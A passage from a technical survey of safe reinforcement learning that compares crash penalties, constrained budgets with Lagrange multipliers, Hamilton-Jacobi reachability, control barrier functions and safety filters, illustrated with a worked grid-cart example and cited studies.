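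The bound grows exponentially with the time to failure because of the division by γᵀ. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty that arrives 20 steps after the fatal mistake is discounted to 12% of its size, so it must be more than eight times larger to have the same effect as an immediate penalty. Meanwhile, the policy can keep collecting rewards until it fails.

These figures are always sufficient but often larger than necessary. For the cart, where the reward can reach 4 and failure takes at most three steps, the bound is about 25, more than five times the required 4.56.

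### How the reward and the discount factor change the penalty

Raising the discount factor lowers every figure in the table, but it can have the opposite effect when safe behaviour earns negative rewards. Suppose the cart loses a point at every step until the episode ends. A cart that stays safe forever loses a discounted total of 10 points when γ = 0.9 and 100 points when γ = 0.99. A crash stops the losses, so the penalty must exceed 9 and 99 respectively to make crashing worse than staying safe.

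Massiani and colleagues work out both effects exactly for a robot on a shelf. The robot loses a point per second until it reaches the far end of the shelf, but if it drives over the near edge, it gains a point per second during the one-second fall. Their discount has a time constant τ, the delay after which a reward counts for 37% of its size. With the shelf length and speed they use in their plots, the minimum penalty is about 59 when τ is 0.2 seconds, 4.4 when τ is 1 second and 5.4 when τ is 10 seconds. The penalty must be large when τ is small because discounting shrinks it by the time the robot lands, and it rises again when τ is large because the points lost on the long drive to safety count for more.

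The minimum penalty for their simulated satellite depends heavily on the reward. The satellite must neither fall onto the planet nor drift out of radio range, and the discount factor is 0.6. If it earns 1 point only for resting at its target height, any positive penalty is enough. If it earns the point anywhere near that height, whatever its speed, it also collects rewards while moving too fast to be saved, and the minimum penalty rises to 111. A third reward, which subtracts points for high speed and thruster use, makes some viable states look worse than unviable ones and raises the minimum to 136.

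The safest designs therefore give positive rewards only inside the kernel and negative rewards only outside it, but designers rarely know exactly where the boundary is. The cart's reward for speed does the opposite, because the highest speeds are mostly unviable.

A crash penalty is enough to identify the kernel, even with no task reward. If the cart's only reward is −1 for a crash, the optimal value is 0 in all 40 viable states and negative in all ten unviable states. It is −1 at (1, 2), −0.9 at (3, 3) and −0.81 at (6, 4), because each of these states is one step further from the crash than the one before. A learner can in principle find these values by trial and error, without running the deletion procedure.

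### The trouble with very large penalties

The theorem that larger penalties do no harm applies to exact optimal values, but most learners work with estimates. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) warns that too large a penalty can make training numerically unstable when the learner approximates its values, as a neural network does.

In the cart environment, for example, no safe plan from any state returns more than about 8.05 points. With a penalty of 1,000, the network must represent values from about 8 down to almost −1,000. An error of 1% of that range is about 10 points, which is more than the best safe plan returns.

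A large penalty can also discourage useful exploration. Coasting is the first step of the best safe plan from (2, 1), but it leads to (1, 1), where two of the three actions crash. Suppose the penalty is 100 and the policy still acts at random after its first move. Coasting first then has an expected return of about −80. Braking first stops the cart at (2, 0), where no single action can crash it, and has an expected return of about −60. These returns favor braking, so the learner may take a long time to discover that coasting is safe when braking follows. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, who built the Safety Gym benchmark, note in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent may learn nothing if the penalty is too severe.

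Massiani and colleagues therefore expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. They leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network represents the values. A network uses the same parameters for different states, so lowering its estimate for an unviable state can also lower its estimates for viable states nearby. If training also rewards random action choices, as SAC does, no finite penalty is exactly sufficient, but a large enough one comes as close to sufficient as the designer likes.

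The assumption about time to failure can also be false. The closer the hovering spaceship starts to the lowest point at which it can hover, the more slowly it sinks, so no single T covers all its unviable states. Massiani and colleagues answer that such delays usually come from a flaw in the model near the boundary. They cite a model of landing honeybees in which touchdown takes infinitely long. Real bees land because they extend their legs and touch the surface before the predicted trajectory ends.

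The designer can reduce the problem by applying the penalty when the system leaves the kernel instead of when it fails, so that the discount no longer weakens it. In the table's example with γ = 0.9, a penalty of 10 is then enough however long failure takes, because the rewards outside the kernel cannot add up to more than 10. But the designer must then know where the kernel ends, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. A rough warning sign can still help if it appears only in states where failure is already unavoidable.

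### From a penalty to a budget

Geibel and Wysotzki object that a designer who sets a penalty doesn't know how much risk will result. Setting it at 50 doesn't specify how often the system may fail, and the designer learns how often it does fail only by training a policy and counting the failures. Ray and colleagues similarly argue that no formula turns a safety requirement into the right penalty before training, and that even a penalty that produces a safe final policy does not limit failures during training. They prefer to state the requirement directly.

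The usual way to do so is a *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost, separate from the reward, and a limit d. The problem is to find the policy π that

maximizes J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected total reward and J_C the expected total cost. Some researchers discount the costs and others do not. If a crash costs 1, ends the episode and is not discounted, the expected cost equals the probability of crashing, as Geibel and Wysotzki prove.

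Keeping the cost separate from the reward lets a designer double the cart's reward for speed without having to change the limit on crashes. Ray and colleagues add that a cost for striking a person applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another. Critics reply that someone still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake in it can produce an unsafe agent. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that risk but note that any technique for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs.

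### How the cart spends a 10% allowance

Suppose the designer removes the penalty and allows the cart to crash in 10% of the episodes that start at (2, 1). A safe episode returns at most 1 and a crash at most 2.8. The best policy uses the whole allowance, for an expected return of

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 1.18.

The cart always coasts to (1, 1), where it brakes with probability 90% and accelerates into the wall with probability 10%. All of these crashes are avoidable, but the budget makes them worth 0.18 points per episode.

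A designer can rule this out by requiring the policy to choose the same action every time it is in the same state. From a fixed start, such a policy crashes either always or never, so a 10% limit has the same effect as a ban. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm searches for such policies by starting with nearly all the weight on avoiding failure, then giving the task more weight until the risk passes the limit. In general, though, the best policy under a budget chooses some of its actions at random.

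### Letting the price adjust itself

Most learners handle a budget with the *Lagrangian method*, which turns it back into a price. The method multiplies the excess cost by a number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and subtracts the result from the reward:

J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d).

The learner improves the policy for the current λ and then updates λ itself:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. The price rises while the cost exceeds the budget and falls when the cost is below it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the multiplier a "learned price of constraint violation". *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) supplies the theoretical basis. It proves that, for a broad class of policies, finding the best price gives the same optimal value as solving the constrained problem directly.

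On the cart, a deliberate crash gains 1.8 points, so the best penalty for crashing is 1.8. With that penalty, the formula gives the correct optimal return, 1.18. But the penalty exactly cancels the gain from each extra crash, so the formula gives 1.18 for every crash probability from 0 to 100% and doesn't identify the right policy.

The updates have the same problem. Suppose λ starts at 1.75, the step size is 1, and the learner finds the best policy for each value of λ before the next update.

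1. At 1.75, crashing is worthwhile and the cart always crashes. The crash rate is 90 percentage points over the limit, so λ rises to 2.65.
2. The cart now never crashes. Its crash rate is 10 points under the limit, so λ falls by 0.1 at each update.
3. After nine such updates, λ is back at 1.75 and the cart crashes again.

The crash rate averages 10% over the ten updates because one of the ten policies always hits the wall and the rest never do. A designer who stops training at the wrong moment will deploy the policy that always crashes.

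Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a two-state system. In the viable state, the safe action keeps the system there and earns no reward, while the unsafe action earns a reward of 1 but leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1 and the limit on discounted risk is 0.01. They reduce the problem to choosing θ, the probability of taking the unsafe action. The policy's discounted risk is 0.1θ, so the best policy within the limit has θ = 0.1.

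This policy is optimal only when the penalty is exactly 10. The penalty arrives one step after the reward, so it is discounted to 10 × 0.1 = 1, which cancels the reward. Every mixture of the two actions then scores 0, including the one that always fails. The optimal policy always fails if the penalty is slightly smaller and never fails if it is slightly larger. Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to problems that allow some risk. Their theorem avoids this difficulty because it allows no risk.

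In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) construct a related example, in which no weighted sum of the rewards produces the desired policy. They address this by making the multiplier part of the state and updating it while the policy runs. With this method, the cart would repeat the ten-update cycle in operation and crash once every ten episodes.

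### Why the price overshoots

Real learners improve the policy only a little between price updates, which can also make the cost oscillate around its limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain that the standard update adds up past violations, so the price keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already coming down. By the time the cost reaches the limit, the price is too high, and the cost falls well below the limit. The price then drops too far, and the cost climbs past the limit again.

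They borrow a standard fix from control engineering, adding one term that responds to the current violation and another that responds to how fast the cost is rising. The penalty can then increase before a large violation builds up. In their example of a four-legged robot with a cost limit of 200, these terms damped the swings and greatly reduced the violations.

The multiplier still needs careful tuning. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a high initial multiplier makes early exploration safer but can hold back progress on the task, while a low one delays safe behaviour. If the multiplier changes too quickly, it oscillates, and if it changes too slowly, training is slow. A similar delay occurred with the power-plant controller in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024). The learned multiplier led to fewer violations than the fixed ones,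 but early in training the controller followed the demand for power and broke its temperature limits.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the multiplier update with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to set a separate multiplier for each state. It reports that such networks tend to make the oscillation worse and can penalize safe states near a hazard too heavily. It therefore adds a stabilizing term.

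Even a stable penalty for failure does not guarantee that a particular policy stays within the cost limit. Spoor and colleagues found that the best penalty multiplier varied greatly between tasks and cost limits, and that methods that met the limit on average still produced individual training runs that exceeded it.

Some limits on the crash rate are also impossible to meet. When the cart starts at a random point anywhere on the grid, even the best policy crashes in 20% of episodes, so under a 10% limit the penalty for crashing rises forever.

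### Whether a limit on expected cost is safety

The main objection to budgets is that an average can hide the failures that matter. The cart that crashes on purpose, for example, stays within its budget. In Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues set the limit at an expected 25 unsafe steps per episode of 1,000 steps. A robot meets that limit if it takes 25 unsafe steps in every episode, or if it takes none in 39 episodes out of 40 and spends the whole of the fortieth in contact with a hazard.

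Ray and colleagues mention stricter kinds of constraint, which limit the probability of a high total cost, the average cost of the worst episodes, or the expected cost in each state. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, require the system to be in a safe state at every step. Because the learner does not know all the safe states in advance, they assume that it starts in states known to be safe and that safety changes gradually between neighbouring states.

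Defenders of budgets reply that failure cannot be ruled out in some systems. Geibel and Wysotzki cite a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure rises too high. They consider it inappropriate to count an explosion as lost yield when lives are at stake. Since such states generally cannot be avoided completely, they want the user to set the highest acceptable probability of reaching one and the learner to find the best policy within that limit.

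The cart whose actuator slips one time in ten supports this view. From (2, 1) it has at least a 1% chance of crashing, the chance of two slips in a row, so no policy can guarantee it won't crash. The table shows what the optimal policy does from (2, 1) for different crash penalties, with the same reward and discount factor as before.

| Penalty | Optimal behaviour | Chance of a crash | Expected return before penalties |
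|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Coast, then accelerate | 100% | 2.71 |
| 2 to about 12.1 | Coast, then brake | 10% | 1.09 |
| Above about 12.1 | Brake at once, then stay parked | 1% | 0.11 |

Larger penalties can now do harm. Raising the penalty from 12 to 13 cuts the risk from 10% to 1% but also removes nine-tenths of the return. When no state is certain to be safe, Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to make policies worse at the task, so they suggest limiting the risk instead.

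A 10% budget also has a different effect here than on the cart with reliable brakes. There it allowed deliberate crashes, which the policy could have avoided by giving up only the reward for crashing. Here the best policy within the budget coasts and then brakes, and it crashes only when the actuator slips. The 10% and 1% risks may both be defensible, but setting a budget makes the designer choose between them explicitly, while picking a penalty of 12 or 13 hides that choice.

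## The view that a policy should stay inside a computed safe set

A designer who relies on a crash penalty has to retune it whenever the reward or the discount factor changes. The designer can instead work out which states are viable before setting the task, then train the policy with only the viable actions available.

The viability kernel depends on neither the reward nor the policy, so it can be computed once and reused for every later task and for training or checking any policy. For the cart, the computation gives a list of 90 viable state-action pairs. If the cart is rewarded for its speed and restricted to those pairs, it learns to coast from (2, 1) and then brake, as it would under a large enough penalty.

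The list also helps before any learning has taken place, because a policy that starts in a viable state and picks at random among the viable actions never crashes.

In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) also argue against cost budgets because choosing a budget's size requires tuning or prior knowledge of the environment. A computed safe set doesn't require a budget, but it does require a model of the system or a way to learn the set from data.

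### Safety as the smallest distance to failure

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* replaces the kernel's yes or no for each state with a number that also shows the safety margin. The designer picks a function g(s) that is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it, such as the distance to the wall. Each possible path from s has a smallest value of g, and the safety value V(s) is the largest of these minimums. A state is viable if its safety value is positive.

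For the cart, the best avoiding path is full braking, which covers v(v−1)/2 units. The cart is closest to the wall when it stops, so its safety value is

V(d, v) = d − v(v−1)/2.

At (7, 4) the value is 1, because full braking stops the cart one unit from the wall. At (3, 3) the value is 0, which counts as a crash because the cart reaches the wall even with full braking. At (1, 4) the value is −5, because the cart would need five more units of track just to stop at the wall.

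The value also shows how much room each action uses up. Braking leaves it unchanged, coasting lowers it by v, and accelerating lowers it by 2v + 1 if the cart is below its top speed. At (10, 3) the value is 7. Accelerating lowers it to 0, which puts the cart in an unviable state, while coasting lowers it to 4, which is still viable.

No one needs to guess the best path in advance, because the values satisfy an equation that links each state to the next:

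V(s) = min{g(s), max V(s')},

where s' is the next state and the maximum is over the available actions. The closest approach to failure happens either now, at distance g(s), or later, in which case the best action is the one that leads to the highest value. Starting from V = g and applying this equation repeatedly reproduces the deletion procedure, pass by pass.

In continuous time, this becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi equation that gives the method its name:

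0 = min{g(s) − V(s), max (rate of change of V)}.

Either the system is at its closest point to failure now, or the best action holds V constant. The continuous cart with maximum deceleration A has V = d − v²/(2A). Under full braking, the distance d and the stopping distance v²/(2A) both shrink at rate v, so V does not change.

### Allowing for the worst disturbance

Real systems also face forces that the policy doesn't control, such as wind or a slope. Hamilton-Jacobi methods usually treat these as an opponent that always does the most damage it can:

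V(s) = min{g(s), max over actions of min over disturbances of V(s')}.

In this equation the disturbance may depend on the action that the policy has just chosen. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement in continuous time, where the disturbance can depend on past and present commands but not on future ones. A positive value means the controller can succeed even against the worst disturbance.

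Suppose the continuous cart can brake at 1 metre per second squared, but wind can push it towards the wall at up to 0.5. In the worst case, the wind blows constantly at full strength, leaving a net deceleration of 0.5. At 2 metres per second, this lowers the cart's safety value from d − 2 to d − 4. If the wind could push harder than the brake, the worst-case wind would drive even a stationary cart into the wall.

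The result depends heavily on how much power the designer gives the opponent. If the grid cart's actuator may slip at any step, only the ten parked states are viable. If it may slip only once, a slip on the first step is worst because the cart is moving fastest then. The cart travels v extra units of track, so the safety value becomes d − v(v+1)/2 and 30 states are viable.

Ganai and colleagues acknowledge that planning for the worst case can be too cautious. For random systems, they describe a version that computes the lowest achievable probability of ever failing, which again leaves the designer to decide how much risk to accept.

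The same approach can handle tasks that combine a goal with a failure to avoid. A *reach-avoid* task, for example, might require the cart to reach distance 2 without hitting the wall. Hirsch and colleagues combine five standard tasks of this kind into one, in which the system must stay within given limits until it either reaches a target, which may move, or ends in a chosen set of states at the deadline. The combined task also covers others, such as reaching the goal safely or, failing that, staying safe throughout.

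### Why the safety equation is hard to learn

Exact computation needs a model of how the system moves. A learner without one has to improve its estimates from the transitions it observes. This works well for ordinary discounted rewards because each full round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Such an update is a *contraction*, so it has only one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess.

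The safety equation isn't a contraction. To see what can go wrong, let g = d − 0.5, which puts zero halfway between a surviving cart and a crash, and let the cart stay at −0.5 forever after a crash. The true value of the parked state (1, 0) is 0.5. Suppose a noisy update has pushed the learner's estimate down to −0.2. Braking and coasting both lead back to (1, 0), with its estimate of −0.2, and accelerating leads to the crash at −0.5. The next update gives

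min{0.5, −0.2} = −0.2,

so the learner will classify a perfectly safe parked cart as unsafe forever. Giving every state a value of −100 satisfies the equation too. More data wouldn't help, because these wrong answers are consistent with every transition the learner could observe.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solve this with a discounted equation:

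V(s) = (1−γ) g(s) + γ min{g(s), max V(s')}.

The discount factor γ acts as the probability that the episode continues after each step. With γ = 0.9, the wrong estimate at (1, 0) rises from −0.2 to −0.13, then −0.067, −0.010 and +0.041. After four updates the parked cart counts as safe again, and the estimate keeps rising towards 0.5.

Fisac and colleagues checked the equation by computing safe sets with Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action in each state, and comparing them with analytic and numerical solutions. They then applied it to simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. According to Ganai and colleagues, these included a lunar lander and an 18-variable jumping half-cheetah. The comparisons support the method on systems small enough to solve in other ways, but the half-cheetah has too many variables for a grid computation to check its safe set.

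In *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues use a different discounted equation that also gives a contraction. Ganai and colleagues report that Fisac and colleagues' version contracts more strongly, so learning can converge faster.

### When discounting makes a doomed state look safe

Discounting changes the answer as well as the speed of learning. The unviable state (3, 3), for example, should have a negative value. Its best action leads to (1, 2), one step before the crash. With γ = 0.9, the values are

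V(1, 2) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.40

V(3, 3) = 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × (−0.40) = −0.11.

The sign is correct. With γ = 0.8, V(1, 2) is −0.30 and

V(3, 3) = 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × (−0.30) = +0.26.

The cart now appears safe even though it cannot avoid crashing. The equation includes a 20% chance that the episode ends immediately, while the cart is still 2.5 units clear on this scale, and that outweighs the crash two steps later. The value at (3, 3) has the wrong sign for any discount factor below about 0.871.

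States further from the crash need a discount factor even closer to 1. The table gives the results for all ten unviable states.

| γ | Value at (3, 3) | Value at (6, 4) | Unviable states that appear safe | Updates that guarantee halving an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.26 | +1.31 | 5 of 10 | 4 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | +0.45 | 2 of 10 | 7 |
| 0.95 | −0.30 | −0.01 | 0 of 10 | 14 |
| 0.99 | −0.46 | −0.40 | 0 of 10 | 69 |

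At γ = 0.9, the two errors are at (5, 4) and (6, 4). A policy that relies on these values may accelerate from (10, 3) to (6, 4), which looks safe because its value is +0.45. Braking then takes the cart to (3, 3), where the value turns negative, one step after stopping in time became impossible.

All these errors overstate a state's safety, because the discounted equation mixes the correct minimum with g(s), which is never smaller than that minimum. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the error but slows learning, so learning algorithms often raise the factor gradually during training.

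Another remedy is to give crashes more weight. If the cart stays at −5 after a crash instead of −0.5, all ten unviable states have negative values even at γ = 0.8. But the designer then has to decide how bad a crash should be relative to the distances before it, much like choosing a penalty.

The problem disappears if g is −1 when the cart has failed and 0 otherwise. The discounted values are then the same as those from a crash-only reward, apart from one extra factor of γ, so computing safety and penalizing failure amount to the same calculation. These values have the right sign in every unviable state, but g no longer measures how far the cart is from failure.

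### Newer versions of the equation

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, keep the distance function but discount it in a way that can't change its sign. On the cart, their approach gives

V(s) = min{g(s), γ max V(s')}.

At γ = 0.8, the value is −0.32 at (3, 3) and about −0.26 at (6, 4). Every viable state has a value of exactly 0, because the cart can survive forever and the discount shrinks any positive distance to 0 over time. The sets are correct for any γ between 0 and 1, but the gap between safe and unsafe values shrinks as the time to failure grows. If failure is 20 steps away, the value at γ = 0.8 is only about −0.006, so a small error in a neural network could hide it.

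They tested the method on two small systems. One is a *double integrator*, a point described by its position and speed. The policy pushes it with a force between −1 and 1, much like the continuous cart. The point had to reach a small target region. A neural network with two layers of 64 units learned values close to those of a numerical solver. This tested the values but not the boundary of a safe set, because the point can reach the target from every state.

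The other system is a *Dubins car*, which drives at constant speed and can only steer. It has three state variables, two for position and one for heading, and had to avoid a circular region. This problem has a real boundary, and the learned boundary closely matched a numerical solution of the undiscounted problem. El-Hajj and colleagues show the differences as plots and describe the double-integrator errors as small. Their learner also calculated each update from a known model of the motion, so the results provide little evidence about learning from a system whose rules are unknown.

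*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the smallest distance with a cost that adds up over time, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. It proves that the states with a negative total cost are exactly those that can reach the target set. It also measures the error of the learned values against a numerical solution on one classical benchmark.

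A value can also reward the system for reaching safety instead of measuring how close it comes to failure. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a *safe-arrival value*, which is βᵏ if the system first reaches a known safe region after k steps without failing on the way, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor β is between 0 and 1.

For the cart, the parked states can serve as the known safe region. From (6, 3), full braking stops the cart in three steps, so the value is 0.729 at β = 0.9 and 0.125 at β = 0.5. From (3, 3), the value is 0 for any β. The paper proves that, for a fixed policy, discounting doesn't change which states have a positive value. But the designer has to supply the safe region, and a system that could avoid failure forever without reaching that region would have a value of 0.

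*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) calculates values over a limited horizon, so it doesn't need a discount. It keeps discounting as an option for tasks with a goal, because a discount favors reaching the goal sooner. With a limited horizon, a positive value guarantees safety only until the horizon ends. Three steps are enough to identify every unviable state for the cart, but a short horizon would miss some for the hovering spaceship, which can sink slowly for a long time before it crashes.

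The discounted equation in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) includes the worst-case disturbance. It is a contraction, but it matches the original safety equation only in the limit as γ approaches 1.

### How far back a warning travels

Besides having the wrong sign, a learned safety value can fail because each update passes information about a crash back by only one step. If the cart's values start at g, it takes three rounds of updates before the value at (6, 4) can reflect the crash that follows from it, and a robot may need hundreds.

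*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) updates each state's safety value from the worst moment over a random number of future steps, which averages 1/(1−λ), or 100 when λ = 0.99. The learner may also include its current estimate for the last state, with a probability that falls as the number of steps grows. This makes the update a contraction without discounting the safety value itself.

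They trained safety values for a simulated humanoid robot on flat ground, on rough ground, and with obstacles to avoid. The table shows how often each method classified an unsafe state as safe.

| Method | Flat ground | Rough ground | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted equation, one step | 49.3% | 59.7% | 60.5% |
| Multi-step, λ = 0.99 | 0.2% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| Multi-step method with λ = 0 | 47.4% | 60.2% | 59.6% |

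With λ = 0, the method looks only one step ahead and doesn't apply the usual discount, yet it does about as badly as the discounted equation. This suggests that slow transfer of information caused most of the errors, rather than the discounting flaw that affects the cart. Limited training may also matter, since each method had only 2,000 steps.

On a real robot, the error rates were higher. The multi-step method with λ = 0.99 misclassified 20.3% of unsafe states when people pushed the robot on flat ground and 30.5% when they threw balls at it, compared with 45.2% and 72.2% for the discounted equation. In the pushing test, λ = 0.5 had a slightly lower error rate than λ = 0.99, at 18.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensors make the distant future harder to predict, so looking less far ahead can be more reliable.

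These figures compare the learned values with the outcomes of recorded runs, not with an exact solution. The labels are based on the assumption that a robot still safe at the end of a run would have stayed safe. The values also describe one already trained policy. A state from which that policy falls may still be viable, because a better policy might have recovered.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* uses one learned value for both safety and the task instead of separating them. The policy's safety value is an upper limit on its task value, so a low safety value caps the score of a plan that would earn a high return but lead to failure.

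The safety value depends on the policy, and the policy depends on the combined value, which makes the problem circular. A tiny change in the values can change which action ranks highest and so change the policy abruptly. The paper's method therefore updates the safety value quickly and the combined value slowly, so that the safety estimate can track the changing policy. In tests on standard simulated control tasks with adversarial disturbances, the trained policies had almost no safety violations.

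The designer again has to decide how rewards relate to safety distances, because the combined value must express both on comparable scales. A new task also requires retraining, whereas a separately computed safe set would still apply.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* is another way to describe a safe set. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the set and zero on its edge. In every state of the set, at least one available command must satisfy

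dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The value of h may fall, but it must fall more slowly as it gets closer to zero. If the system always follows this rule, h never drops below its starting value times e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative.

For the continuous cart, setting h to the distance from the wall, d, does not work because the distance shrinks at the rate v whatever the brake is doing at that moment. At 1 metre from the wall and 2 metres per second, with α = 1, the rule requires h to fall at no more than 1 metre per second, but it is falling at 2, and no command can change that immediately.

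Subtracting the stopping distance solves the problem:

h = d − v²/(2A).

Under full braking h stays constant, so full braking always satisfies the rule inside the set. With A = 1, α = 1 and a speed of 2 metres per second, the rule allows full acceleration at 6 metres from the wall. At 4 metres it allows coasting, at 3 metres it requires braking of at least 0.5 metres per second squared, and at 2 metres it requires full braking. The cart therefore slows down gradually instead of braking only at the last moment.

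The rule fails if the designer overestimates how hard the cart can brake. Suppose the designer assumes A = 2 but the true value is 1. At 2 metres per second, the assumed edge of the safe set is 1 metre from the wall, and the rule requires that h not fall there. But h falls at 1 metre per second even under full braking, and the cart hits the wall because it needs 2 metres to stop.

A designer can also choose a barrier function that is too cautious. With A = 1, the function h = d − v² always leaves a command that satisfies the rule, but it requires 4 metres of room at 2 metres per second. That is twice the true stopping distance, so the function excludes many viable states. A valid barrier function guarantees a safe set, but not necessarily the largest one. The Hamilton-Jacobi value marks the largest safe set, so Ganai and colleagues hope that learning it will avoid the caution of barrier-based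 methods.

The rule must also hold continuously, but most policies act at intervals. When the cart is 4 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second, the rule allows it to coast. If it coasts for a second and a half, it ends up 1 metre from the wall, too close to stop. A designer has to include the control interval in the barrier or leave extra room.

### What exact computation costs

Finding a barrier function takes insight into the system, while the Hamilton-Jacobi method can compute the safe set for any system with a known model and few enough state variables. It usually stores a value at every point of a grid. With 100 points per variable and four bytes per value, each added variable multiplies the memory by 100, from 4 MB for three variables to 4 TB for six.

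| State variables | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 thousand | 40 kilobytes |
| 3 | 1 million | 4 megabytes |
| 4 | 100 million | 400 megabytes |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 4 terabytes |
| 18 | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10³⁶ bytes |

Each update must also compare actions at every grid point, and the worst-case version must compare combinations of actions and disturbances. A coarser grid requires less computation but locates the safe set's boundary less precisely. According to Ganai and colleagues, practical uses of the grid method have involved at most six state variables.

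Special structure can reduce the computation needed, as it does for the cart, whose formula needs no grid. Some methods split a system into smaller parts, and Ganai and colleagues cite results from such methods for systems with up to ten variables. These methods depend on assumptions that many robots don't satisfy.

Designers can also compute the safe set for a simpler model of the machine. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) did this for a four-rotor drone by treating it as a point mass. The drone learned to fly by trial and error without crashing, and it moved away safely when a strong external disturbance began. The framework also monitored how well its model matched the drone's actual behavior, and intervened when confidence in the safety guarantee fell. This is encouraging evidence that a simple model can protect a more complex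 machine, but it comes from a single vehicle.

If the model is wrong and nobody checks it, the computed set can give false confidence. If a cart's brakes have worn, for example, the old set still includes states from which the cart can no longer stop in time. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, by Shih, Meier and Rai, points out that designers often compute safe sets in advance as if they knew the dynamics perfectly. It proposes starting with a cautious set and updating it as the robot gathers information about its dynamics.

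### What learned safe sets give up

Neural networks avoid the grid. Ganai and colleagues list learned methods for systems with up to 112 state variables, based on readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. But the proofs that learning converges generally assume that the learner can store a separate value for each state or calculate each update exactly, and a network can do neither. El-Hajj and colleagues note that fitting a network after each update may destroy the contraction, and they leave open whether their method always converges.

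Barrier functions have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues point out that a learned barrier must satisfy its rule throughout a continuous space, but training usually enforces the rule only at sampled states. Someone must still verify the states in between. Sum-of-squares programming, which constructs polynomial barriers together with a proof, requires too much computation as the number of state variables grows.

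Contraction offers one way to check a learned value after training. If one more exact update would change no state's value by more than ε, no value is wrong by more than ε/(1−γ). For the cart at γ = 0.99, the value at (6, 4) is −0.40, so its sign is certain if ε is below about 0.004. At γ = 0.95, the value is only −0.012, so ε must be below about 0.0006.

This check is easy for the cart's 50 states. For a network with 18 inputs, nobody can update every state, and a small error at a million sampled states doesn't rule out a large one elsewhere. El-Hajj and colleagues suggest that a recent method for certifying learned reachability values may extend to theirs, but they have not yet shown this.

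## The view that unsafe actions should be corrected

A designer can also let the policy output any action and put a safety filter between the policy and the actuators. The learning algorithm and the reward can stay as they are.

A correct filter protects the system from the first action and works equally well for an untrained policy, whereas a crash penalty has no effect until the learner has crashed and learned from it. If the braking cart's filter accepts only the 90 viable state-action pairs and brakes otherwise, no policy can crash the cart from a viable state. The designer also has less to verify, because safety depends on the filter and its model of the system rather than on a neural network that changes throughout training.

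A learner can still find a good policy when a filter corrects its unsafe actions. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) prove in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* that if an algorithm converges to the best policy in an environment, the same algorithm with their filter converges to the best safe policy. The proof assumes that the filter's model covers everything the system can do, that the filter locates obstacles to within a known error, and that every state reached through safe actions offers at least one more safe action.

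### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 47 studies of methods that guarantee safety during both training and use, and found that they change actions in three ways:

- *Masking* removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses.
- *Replacement* swaps an unsafe choice for a backup action, such as full braking or a random safe action.
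- *Projection* moves an unsafe choice to the nearest safe action.

At (6, 3) all of them make the cart brake, because braking is the only viable action. They differ at (7, 3), where the cart can safely brake or coast. Suppose the policy brakes there with probability 10%, coasts with 30% and accelerates with 60%.

| Filter | Cart brakes | Cart coasts |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 25% | 75% |
| Replacement by full braking | 70% | 30% |
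| Replacement by a random safe action | 40% | 60% |
| Projection | 10% | 90% |

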